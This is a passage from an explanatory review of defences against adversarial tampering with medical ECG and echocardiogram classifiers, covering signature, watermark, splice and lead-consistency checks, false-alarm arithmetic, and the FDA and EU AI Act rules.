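One test used only clean recordings. In the other, 50% were clean, and 25%, 15% and 10% had perturbations of increasing strength (10, 50 and 75 for the PhysioNet data). On this mixed set, decorrelation, partitioning and their combination all left fewer mistakes than the ordinary ensemble on the PhysioNet data, and the combined method did considerably better than the others on the twelve-lead data. On clean twelve-lead recordings, the ordinary ensemble was slightly better, and the adversarially trained ensembles were the worst.

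On the mixed PhysioNet set, the combined method's advantage comes entirely from placing the recordings it misdiagnoses nearer the top of the list for clinicians to read, since its diagnoses are no more accurate than the ordinary ensemble's. Suppose the set contains 1,000 recordings and all the attacks are PGD. If clinicians read none of the recordings, the ordinary ensemble makes about 408 mistakes and the combined method about 415.

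That ordering is much less reliable for errors made without an attack. Wiedeman and Wang measured how often the ensemble was uncertain when it was wrong, again averaged over all thresholds. For the combined method, the result was 68.3 under PGD at strength 50 but only 19.6 on clean PhysioNet recordings. The three networks usually agree on their mistakes on clean recordings, so the doubt score does little to help clinicians find them.

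The simulation also favors the ensemble because half of the recordings had been altered, far more than any clinic should expect, and because it doesn't account for clinicians disagreeing about difficult traces. Wiedeman and Wang acknowledge that the best arrangement would depend on how harmful each kind of error is and how many cases the clinicians have time to read.

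## Can a recording be checked without relying on the classifier?

A hospital can check a recording without relying on the classifier. The strongest check is a digital signature, which exposes any change made to the file after signing. Other checks compare the ECG with a second sensor, look for splices, read a hidden watermark or test whether the leads are consistent with each other. Researchers have tried some of these other checks on replaced or spliced ECGs, but apparently none on small adversarial perturbations.

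### Comparing the ECG with blood pressure

Each heartbeat produces an electrical signal and then a pulse of pressure in the arteries. Someone who alters only the ECG may leave the two out of step. In *Detecting data manipulation attacks on physiological sensor measurements in wearable medical systems* (2018), researchers built a detector on this idea. It needs a continuous pressure waveform, not the two numbers that an arm cuff gives, and it works on three seconds at a time:

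1. Rescale the ECG and the pressure so that each runs from 0 to 1.
2. Plot one against the other at every instant, which traces a curve.
3. Lay a grid of 50 by 50 cells over the plot and mark every cell that the curve enters.
4. Rebuild this image twice, once from patterns in the wearer's own ECG and pressure, and once from patterns in the wearer's pressure paired with other people's ECGs. Raise an alarm if the second version is closer to the original image.

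Every wearer needs a separate detector, trained on ten minutes of their own recordings. The researchers expect to retrain it as the wearer's health changes, and more often for people with heart disease. They built detectors for 33 people and tested each on 25 minutes of that person's later recordings.

| ECG shown to the detector | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.78% false alarms |
| From another person in the group of 33 | 0.47% missed |
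| From a person outside the group | 1.14% missed |
| Synthetic, imitating the wearer | 1.77% missed |
| Synthetic, with a changed heart rate | 1.31% missed |

The detector rarely missed a replacement, but its false alarms would be a nuisance in continuous monitoring. At a false alarm rate of 3.78%, the 1,200 three-second windows in an hour would produce about 45 false alarms. The researchers prefer false alarms to missed attacks. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss shorter alterations.

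These results don't carry over to small perturbations. The researchers did not test added noise because they assumed the wearer or a caregiver would see it, but the clinicians in Han and colleagues' experiment often could not pick out a smooth perturbation. The grid is also coarse. If the ECG spans 1 millivolt, each cell covers 20 microvolts, so a 10-microvolt perturbation moves the curve by half a cell.

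The detector may also have caught most of the altered ECGs on timing alone. Every altered ECG in the tests came from another heart or from a computer model, so its beats would seldom line up with the wearer's pressure pulses. An adversarial perturbation usually doesn't change when the beats occur, so a timing check would usually miss it.

The method also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the pressure signal. It might be easier to provide a pulse sensor than to record a pressure waveform. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) describes a check that compares the ECG with the timing of the pulse. That check was designed to stop people from fooling systems that identify them by ECG, not to protect a diagnosis.

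### Looking for spliced heartbeats

If an alteration leaves joins in the ECG itself, it can be detected without a second sensor. In *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025) trained networks to find where part of another person's ECG had been inserted. They recorded 54 people sitting, standing, bending over, climbing stairs, jumping, walking and running. They cut the recordings into four-second segments and combined segments from two people doing the same activity, blending each join over about five samples, or a hundredth of a second.

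The table shows accuracy for the six tampering patterns, on test sets in which half the segments were unaltered. The hybrid model combines a convolutional network, which picks out local shapes, with a transformer, which relates distant parts of the segment.

| Part replaced | Joins | Convolutional network | ResNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half | 1 | 97.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Last quarter | 1 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
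| Third quarter | 2 | 99.5% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Three separate tenths | 5 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Four random twentieths | Up to 8 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Ten random twentieths | Up to 20 | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |

The networks detected splicing more reliably when four scattered pieces, totalling a fifth of the segment, had been replaced than when a single half had been. This suggests that they respond mainly to the joins and less to another person's heartbeat. A perturbation spread over the whole recording has no joins. One that covers only part of the recording has edges, but an attacker could fade it in and out gradually. The study is therefore good evidence about detecting splicing, but it provides almost no evidence about detecting small perturbations.

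The reported accuracy may be too high even for splicing. Deshpande and colleagues overlapped neighbouring segments by 30% and divided them among training, validation and test sets, and they don't describe keeping each person's segments in the same set. The volunteers were also young, with the four groups' average ages between 22 and 30. An arrhythmia can make one beat look very different from the next, and the study doesn't show how often the networks would mistake that for tampering.

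When an entire segment has been replaced, it has no joins inside it, so the researchers propose a separate network that checks whose heart produced it. Small perturbations would probably pass that check too, because they leave a person's identifying features largely intact, as Chen and colleagues point out in ECGadv.

### A mark inside the waveform

A watermark is a hidden message that software adds to the ECG voltages themselves, so that it stays with the recording when the file changes format. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECGGuard*, describe a system with two networks, a generator that embeds the message and a detector that reads it. The generator computes

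y = x + α · R(x, m)

Here x is a 2.84-second single-lead ECG, m is a 32-bit message, R is the pattern that the generator produces for that ECG and message, and α sets the pattern's strength. The detector receives only the marked ECG. It estimates whether a mark is present and how likely each bit is to be 1.

On average, the detector read 98.6% of the bits correctly. If errors are independent, it reads all 32 bits correctly only about 64% of the time (0.986³²). The researchers therefore use half the bits for error correction, which leaves 16 for the message. They encode each group of four message bits as eight bits, chosen so that any two valid groups differ in at least four places. A group with one wrong bit is then still closest to the correct one. With this correction, the detector recovered the message perfectly from 99.95% of undamaged segments.

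The mark also remained readable after most ordinary damage. The detector recovered the whole message from more than 99.9% of segments after a shift in time, about 98% after a tenth of the samples were lost from the start or middle, and 96.1% after filtering to 0.5–100 Hz. When half the data packets were missing, it recovered the message from 33% of segments.

The mark's robustness makes it poor at revealing small perturbations. The detector still read 99.5% of messages after the researchers added random noise about a tenth as large as the ECG. On a trace with a standard deviation of 150 microvolts, that is 15 microvolts, more than many adversarial perturbations need. An attacker could probably change the diagnosis and leave the message readable. The mark is more useful for detecting a substituted ECG, which would have no mark or would carry another patient's identifier. But ECGGuard uses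 no secret key, so anyone with the generator could mark a forged ECG. Chen, Wang and colleagues excluded deliberate forgery and removal from their work.

Other watermarks can reveal tampering because they break easily. One old method stores the message in the last binary digit of selected samples, and in the ECGGuard tests even rescaling the trace destroyed it. However, that version used only 16 of 1,024 samples, so an attacker could alter the other 1,008 without changing the message. To expose every change, a fragile mark would have to depend on the whole recording and on a secret, but it would then also raise an alarm after harmless filtering. Reversible marks, which let software restore the exact original, can show where someone changed the signal, but they too fail after ordinary transmission noise.

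### Does the mark change the diagnosis?

A watermark is itself a perturbation, and ECGGuard's is large. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11 decibels, the mark is typically 28% as large as the ECG. On the same 150-microvolt trace, that is about 42 microvolts, four times the 10 microvolts that Jia and Liao treat as invisible. In ECGGuard's example, the mark appears as a small ripple along the trace.

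To limit the harm, they trained the generator alongside an arrhythmia classifier and penalised marks that changed the classifier's output. They then measured sensitivity to ventricular beats, the share of these abnormal beats that a classifier recognises. The table shows by how many percentage points the mark reduced this sensitivity.

| Test | Loss with the penalty | Loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
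| Classifier used in training the mark | 1.6 | 35.0 |
| New patients, classifier used in training the mark | 12.2 | 67.0 |
| Separately trained classifiers | 10.3 | 33.5 |
| Recordings from another database | 50.3 | Not reported |

The first row is the most favourable, because the watermarking networks had trained on about 80% of the test segments. The 10.3-point loss in the third row is an average, and the worst case lost 34.9 points. On the other database, sensitivity fell from 67.4% to 17.1%. In the main test, the classifier labelled most of the missed ventricular beats as normal. Overall accuracy still rose slightly, from 89.1% to 89.7%, because normal beats made up 89% of the data, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

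Weaker watermarks may be safer. At 25 decibels, where the watermark is about 6% as large as the ECG, the detector recovered 98.0% of messages and the classifier lost no sensitivity to ventricular beats. That result comes from the favourable conditions of the first row, so it may not hold for new patients or other classifiers. Anyone adding a watermark to protect a classifier would need to test it on that classifier first.

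### Signing the file

Adding a digital signature does not alter the ECG recording. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file still matches the signature. If an attacker changes one sample by even the smallest step the file can store, the hash changes and the check fails. The attacker would need the private key to produce a valid signature for the altered file.

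A digital signature works equally well for ECGs and echocardiograms because it depends on the stored bits, not on what they represent. It needs no training on patient data and almost never raises a false alarm on an unaltered file. But it cannot distinguish an attack from legitimate processing. Filtering an ECG or shrinking an ultrasound frame invalidates the signature, so a hospital has to keep the signed original and check it before any of these steps.

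A signature and a watermark can be combined, but a signature that covers only the watermark's message would not protect the waveform around it. A common type of signature also has 512 bits, and ECGGuard embeds 16 bits per 2.84 seconds, so it would need about 91 seconds of ECG to carry one. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest using signatures to detect forged messages, but note that signatures would not stop someone from removing the watermark.

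Where a recording is signed matters more than the mathematics of the signature. Modern machines usually turn the voltage into numbers at the front end, for example in the module that joins the lead cables (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007, *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*). That is the earliest point at which a device could sign. If the private key stays inside the device, a clinic that alters an ECG before sending it to an insurer will break the signature, but a clinic that keeps the key in its own software can alter the ECG before signing it. The signed data should also include the patient and the date, or an old recording would pass as a new one.

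### Do the leads agree?

The leads of a twelve-lead ECG offer a check that needs neither a key nor a second sensor. Three of them compare the voltages at the right arm (RA), left arm (LA) and left leg (LL):

I = LA − RA, II = LL − RA, III = LL − LA

Adding leads I and III cancels LA, so lead II must equal their sum at every instant. The other three limb leads, aVR, aVL and aVF, must also add up to zero. *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients* used both rules to find and exclude faulty recordings.

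Suppose leads I, III and II read 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80 millivolts, so that I and III add up to II. An attack lowers I and III by 0.01 and raises II by 0.01. The sum of I and III is now 0.78 and II is 0.81, a gap of 0.03 millivolts. FGSM leaves a gap wherever all three gradients are non-zero, because it moves each lead up or down by exactly ε and three equal steps cannot cancel. The gap is either ε or 3ε.

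The check has to tolerate small mismatches in real recordings. Pham, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ECG Image Representations via Dual Physiological-Aware Alignments*, calculated lead III from leads I and II in three public collections and compared it with the stored lead. The average signal-to-noise ratio was between 46 and 90 decibels. At 46 decibels, the mismatch is about 0.5% of the lead's size, or less than 1 microvolt on a lead with a typical size of 150 microvolts. A 10-microvolt gap should therefore be easy to detect, although an average can hide poor recordings with larger mismatches.

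But a perturbation that preserves the relation between leads I, II and III passes the check. If lead I falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and lead II rises from 0.80 to 0.81, lead III only has to rise from 0.30 to 0.32 for I + III to still equal II. The six chest leads have no exact relation like this, so an attacker could change only those. SCAR, the universal attack by Jia and Liao, allows its largest changes on five of them. The check also can't be used on a single-lead recording.

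Agreement between the limb leads also doesn't show that the electrodes measured the heart correctly. *On Recording the Unipolar ECG Limb Leads* explains that modern machines record leads I and II and calculate the other four limb leads. A wearable device described in *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* does the same in software. Because the other leads are calculated from I and II, they agree with them whatever signal reached the electrodes. Measuring I, II and III separately would not help, because interference that adds 0.01 millivolts at the left arm raises I and lowers III by the same amount, so the leads would still agree.

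If someone swaps the two arm electrodes, the trace is wrong, but leads I and III still add up to lead II. In the example above, I becomes −0.50, II becomes 0.30 and III becomes 0.80. *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal* found swapped limb electrodes in 11 of 1,000 ECGs.

As far as is known, nobody has published a test of the lead check against adversarial perturbations. A simple test would apply existing twelve-lead attacks, measure how far the altered leads depart from the expected relation, and then repeat the attacks with the relation enforced. The difference in success rate would show how much enforcing the relation hinders attacks. Software could also discard the four dependent limb leads and recalculate them from I and II, which would remove any inconsistent change to those four but leave changes to the other eight leads.

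### Which check covers which step?

A signature added after recording cannot reveal interference at the electrode, because the device signs the already disturbed signal. Comparing the ECG with blood pressure might reveal it, since a false beat injected at the electrode has no pressure pulse of its own. However, nobody seems to have tested this, and a real premature beat can also produce a weak pulse. The table applies only if the device adds the mark and the signature, and the attacker controls neither the private key nor the pressure sensor.

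| Where the change happens | Blood pressure | Search for splices | ECGGuard mark | Signature | Lead check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Possibly false beats | Untested | No | No | No |
| Device, before signing | Replaced ECG | Spliced ECG | No | No | Some changes that break the relation |
| Wireless link | Replaced ECG | Spliced ECG | Replacement without the right mark | Any change | Changes that break the relation |
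| Stored file | Replaced ECG, if the file includes pressure | Spliced ECG | Replacement without the right mark | Any change | Changes that break the relation |
| Cloud service | Replaced ECG, if the service receives pressure | Spliced ECG | Replacement without the right mark | Any change, if the service checks the original | Changes that break the relation |

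## What should happen when a detector raises an alarm?

When a detector raises an alarm, a clinician should read the recording without relying on the automated answer, and staff should repeat the recording if they can do so quickly. They should not treat the alarm as proof of an attack, because altered recordings are probably rare and even a good detector flags some clean ones.

### How many alarms would be right?

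Suppose a group of hospitals runs a detector on 100,000 ECGs a year. It catches 95% of altered recordings and has a 1% false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

(0.95 × altered recordings) / (0.95 × altered recordings + 0.01 × clean recordings)

The result depends heavily on how many recordings someone has altered.

| Altered recordings | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
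|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 at most | About 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | About 1,000 | About 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |

All the attacks on heart classifiers described so far were experiments, so the first row may be more realistic than the last. In the third row, the detector also misses 5 of the 100 altered recordings. An ECG in that row that raises no alarm still has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being altered, down from 1 in 1,000 before the test.

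Reducing false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are correct much more than catching the last few attacks would. If the detector caught all 100 altered recordings, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% instead, the share would rise to 49%. But proving such a low rate would require testing the detector on about 3,000 clean recordings, from patients like those at the hospital that will use it, without a single false alarm.

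The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one test. If a detector checked each heartbeat separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate per beat and independent errors, it would flag at least one beat in about 30% of clean 35-beat ECGs. A detector that checked echocardiogram clips in the same way would flag at least one clip in about 40% of clean 50-clip studies. ECG-Adv-GAN, with its much higher false-alarm rate per beat, would flag almost every clean recording.

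A second test on the flagged recordings can remove many false alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it clears 95% of the clean recordings and catches 90% of the altered ones, about 50 false alarms and 86 true ones would remain in the third row, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Two tests that both react to noise would do worse, because they would tend to flag the same clean recordings.

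A digital signature is a better second test because it doesn't depend on what the trace looks like. If the signature is valid, the remaining explanations are interference at the electrode, a compromised device or key, and a false alarm.

### Who would get the false alarms?

Noisy recordings and rare arrhythmias probably cause a disproportionate number of false alarms, because they look unlike most of the clean examples a detector learns from. The figures in this table are invented to show how unevenly false alarms could be distributed.

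| Clean recordings | Number | Share flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 3,000 | 15% | 450 |
| Rare arrhythmia | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| All others | 95,000 | 0.37% | About 350 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | About 1,000 |

The first two groups make up 5% of the recordings but produce 65% of the false alarms. A patient with a rare arrhythmia is about 27 times as likely to get a false alarm as a patient in the third group. The number of noisy recordings is realistic, since 3.3% of the public PhysioNet recordings were too noisy to judge.

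If every alarm delayed the result, the delays would fall mainly on people with poor recordings or uncommon diseases. Some of them would be among the patients who most need a quick answer, such as people who are hard to record because they are trembling or struggling to breathe.

Staff can often fix noise by reattaching an electrode, so a separate quality check should run before the detector and prompt staff to repeat the recording when the signal is poor. This won't help a patient with a persistent rare arrhythmia, whose second ECG will look just as unusual as the first. Raising the detector's threshold for unusual recordings would prevent some alarms for these patients, but it would also let more altered recordings through.

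In its 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers to describe any quality checks on the input data and explain how they suit the intended patients and setting. It also warns that acceptable performance in some groups of patients can mask worse performance in others, and suggests that validation at three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. For a detector, following this advice would mean reporting false alarms by signal quality and hospital as well as by diagnosis.

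### Is it worth withholding the answer?

Withholding the automated answer prevents harm when the alarm is true and may cause harm when it is false. Let W be the harm from acting on a wrong diagnosis and D the harm from delaying a correct one. With 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, withholding does more good than harm only if

95 × W > 999 × D

Withholding would therefore make sense only if a wrong diagnosis were more than 10.5 times as harmful as a delay, or more than 1,000 times as harmful if only one recording in 100,000 were altered. A short delay to a routine report may do almost no harm, so withholding could still make sense there, but in an emergency a delay can be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

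This comparison understates the detector's usefulness because it assumes that the classifier is right about every clean recording. Classifiers probably misread noisy and unusual recordings more often than others. Suppose the classifier misreads 30% of the clean recordings that the detector flags. About 300 of the 999 false alarms would then point to a wrong answer, as would the 95 true ones, which together make up 36% of all alarms. Wang and colleagues suspected that their detector for intensive-care records had caught some ordinary classifier errors. A message to staff should therefore warn that the automated answer may be unreliable, not that someone has tampered with the recording.

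Automatic withholding also makes disruption easier. An attacker who only wants to delay care could trigger a flood of alarms without having to produce a particular diagnosis. The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends weighing benefits and risks before a security event changes how a device normally works. For an ECG classifier, a sensible compromise is to hold back the automated diagnosis but show the trace to a clinician at once.

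### Repeating, reading and investigating

A repeat recording is most useful when a loose electrode or a change to one stored file caused the alarm. It is less useful if someone has tampered with the machine, so the second recording should come from a different machine where possible. Staff should also keep the first recording, because an arrhythmia that comes and goes may be missing from the second.

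A second alarm is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems, because an arrhythmia that caused the first alarm will probably cause the second too. If false alarms were independent, a clean ECG would raise two in a row only once in 10,000 times, so the actual rate is probably higher.

A clinician's reading can protect the patient whether the alarm is true or false. The clinician should be asked for a diagnosis rather than whether the trace was altered, since clinicians in a test of smooth perturbations were much better at recognising the rhythm than at spotting the altered trace. Reading the trace before seeing the classifier's answer is also safer. In echocardiography, a specialist can measure EF by hand, which gives the patient a measurement that doesn't depend on the model. A disagreement with the model would not confirm the alarm, because the two results may differ by several points without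 any attack.

Reviewing the 1,094 alarms in the third row of the first table would take about 91 hours a year at five minutes each. More than nine in ten would involve no attack, and staff who see so many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, a problem called alarm fatigue. The referral experiment by Wiedeman and Wang did not model alarm fatigue.

A single alarm rarely justifies investigating a device, but a cluster may. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a machine that records 1,000 clean ECGs a month should raise about 10 false alarms. If the alarms were independent, it would raise 25 or more by chance in about one month in 20,000. A count that high deserves an investigation, although the cause could be a damaged cable or a ward full of very sick patients rather than an attack.

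Investigators would need the original file, the detector's score, the software version and the identity of the machine. The FDA recommends designing devices to detect and log suspected attacks during normal use and to store security logs outside the device. Someone who controls the machine would find it harder to erase logs kept elsewhere.

The best combination of responses depends on the setting, so the table gives one reasonable plan for each. These plans are based on the arguments above rather than on clinical trials.

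| Response | Emergency department | Routine echo laboratory | Consumer wearable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recording | Immediately, without delaying treatment | Before the patient leaves | Immediately, with advice to sit still |
| Send it to a clinician | The treating doctor reads it at once | A specialist measures EF by hand | After repeated alarms, or sooner if there are symptoms |
| Withhold the automated answer | Hide the diagnosis but show the trace | Hold the EF until the manual measurement is ready | Show "no result", never "normal" |
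| Investigate the device | Later, if alarms cluster on one machine | If alarms cluster on one scanner or transfer route | The maker looks for patterns across users |

Some emergency departments may use software to put the most urgent ECGs first. A flagged ECG has no reliable automated diagnosis, so the software should not send it to the back of the queue. The safest default is to have a person review it promptly.

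The timing of the check matters more in an echo laboratory. The sonographer can record another clip in minutes if the detector runs while the patient is still on the table, but the patient may have to return if it runs overnight. The first problem, though, is finding out how often such a detector would raise false alarms.

For a wearable, the main difficulty is scale. If a million people each record one ECG a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms, with no clinician to read them. A warning about tampering would frighten users without helping them decide what to do. Asking for another recording is easy, but it also gives a dishonest user another attempt. An insurer that accepts these ECGs should therefore be able to see how many attempts came before the one submitted.

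### What US rules require

US rules don't explicitly require a detector for adversarial examples. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is mostly advice, and the FDA uses "should" to mark recommendations. But some of the duties it describes are binding under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet, which the FDA says includes connecting through Bluetooth or USB.

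A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the sale. It must also list the device's software components and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Once the device is in use, it must provide regular updates for known unacceptable weaknesses and fix critical ones as soon as possible.

If the FDA treated a classifier's sensitivity to small perturbations as a known weakness, the duty to fix it would be hard to meet fully, because even the best-defended ECG networks lose accuracy under strong attacks.

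The guidance recommends verifying that incoming data have not changed in transit or storage, which is consistent with the argument for signing recordings. It warns against relying on cyclic redundancy checks, short checksums that catch accidental errors but don't protect against deliberate tampering. It also recommends checking, where appropriate, that values fall within safe limits. This check would catch an impossible voltage but would normally miss a 10-microvolt perturbation.

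One part of the guidance fits classifiers poorly. The FDA lists algorithm changes that don't alter the software's structure or connections among those unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and companies can submit less security documentation for them. But retraining a classifier can change which perturbations fool it. The FDA does say it will consider known security concerns for any type of change.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices covers threats specific to AI, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data, and theft of the model, according to the law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists adversarial training, anomaly detection, input verification and watermarking among the protections the FDA recommends.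 A company could therefore present a detector as one of the recommended protections, but it could also choose others.

The draft does not appear to be final. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, which ranks below the A-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

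### What EU rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a detector. For "high-risk" AI systems, the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires protection against AI-specific weaknesses to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks such as adversarial examples.

The words "where appropriate" in Article 15 leave room for disagreement. A manufacturer could argue that signing each recording inside the device is enough, and that a detector would mostly delay patients with rare diseases. A critic could reply that a signature can't reveal interference at the electrode. The article sets no attack strength, detection rate or false-alarm rate that would settle the matter. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte et al. (2024), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity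 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions by comparing them with research on machine learning.

Article 15 is also unclear about how far it covers insiders. It requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", but the most plausible attackers of a heart model are people who handle recordings at work. A clinic that alters its own ECGs before sending them to an insurer may not fit that description. The passage on adversarial examples doesn't specify who makes them, which supports a broader reading.

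Article 15 does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the starting date at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The earlier date was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update: AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to stop most of the Act from applying directly to medical devices, although they made that change for machinery.

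An AI medical device counts as high-risk under these product rules only if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Even for those devices, the Commission could allow limits on certain requirements, including those of Article 15, where other product laws already give equal or better protection. It must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will allow them, and any limit must leave the overall level of protection unchanged.

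Many older classifiers will be exempt, because the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers every unit of a model, so a company could sell new units of the same ECG classifier in 2032 without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect some public hospitals. If retraining doesn't count as a significant design change, a company could also retrain an exempt classifier repeatedly without losing the exemption.

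Article 15 requires makers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but doesn't expressly require them to publish its accuracy under attack. A hospital that wants that figure, or a detector's false-alarm rate for each diagnosis, may have to ask for it before buying.
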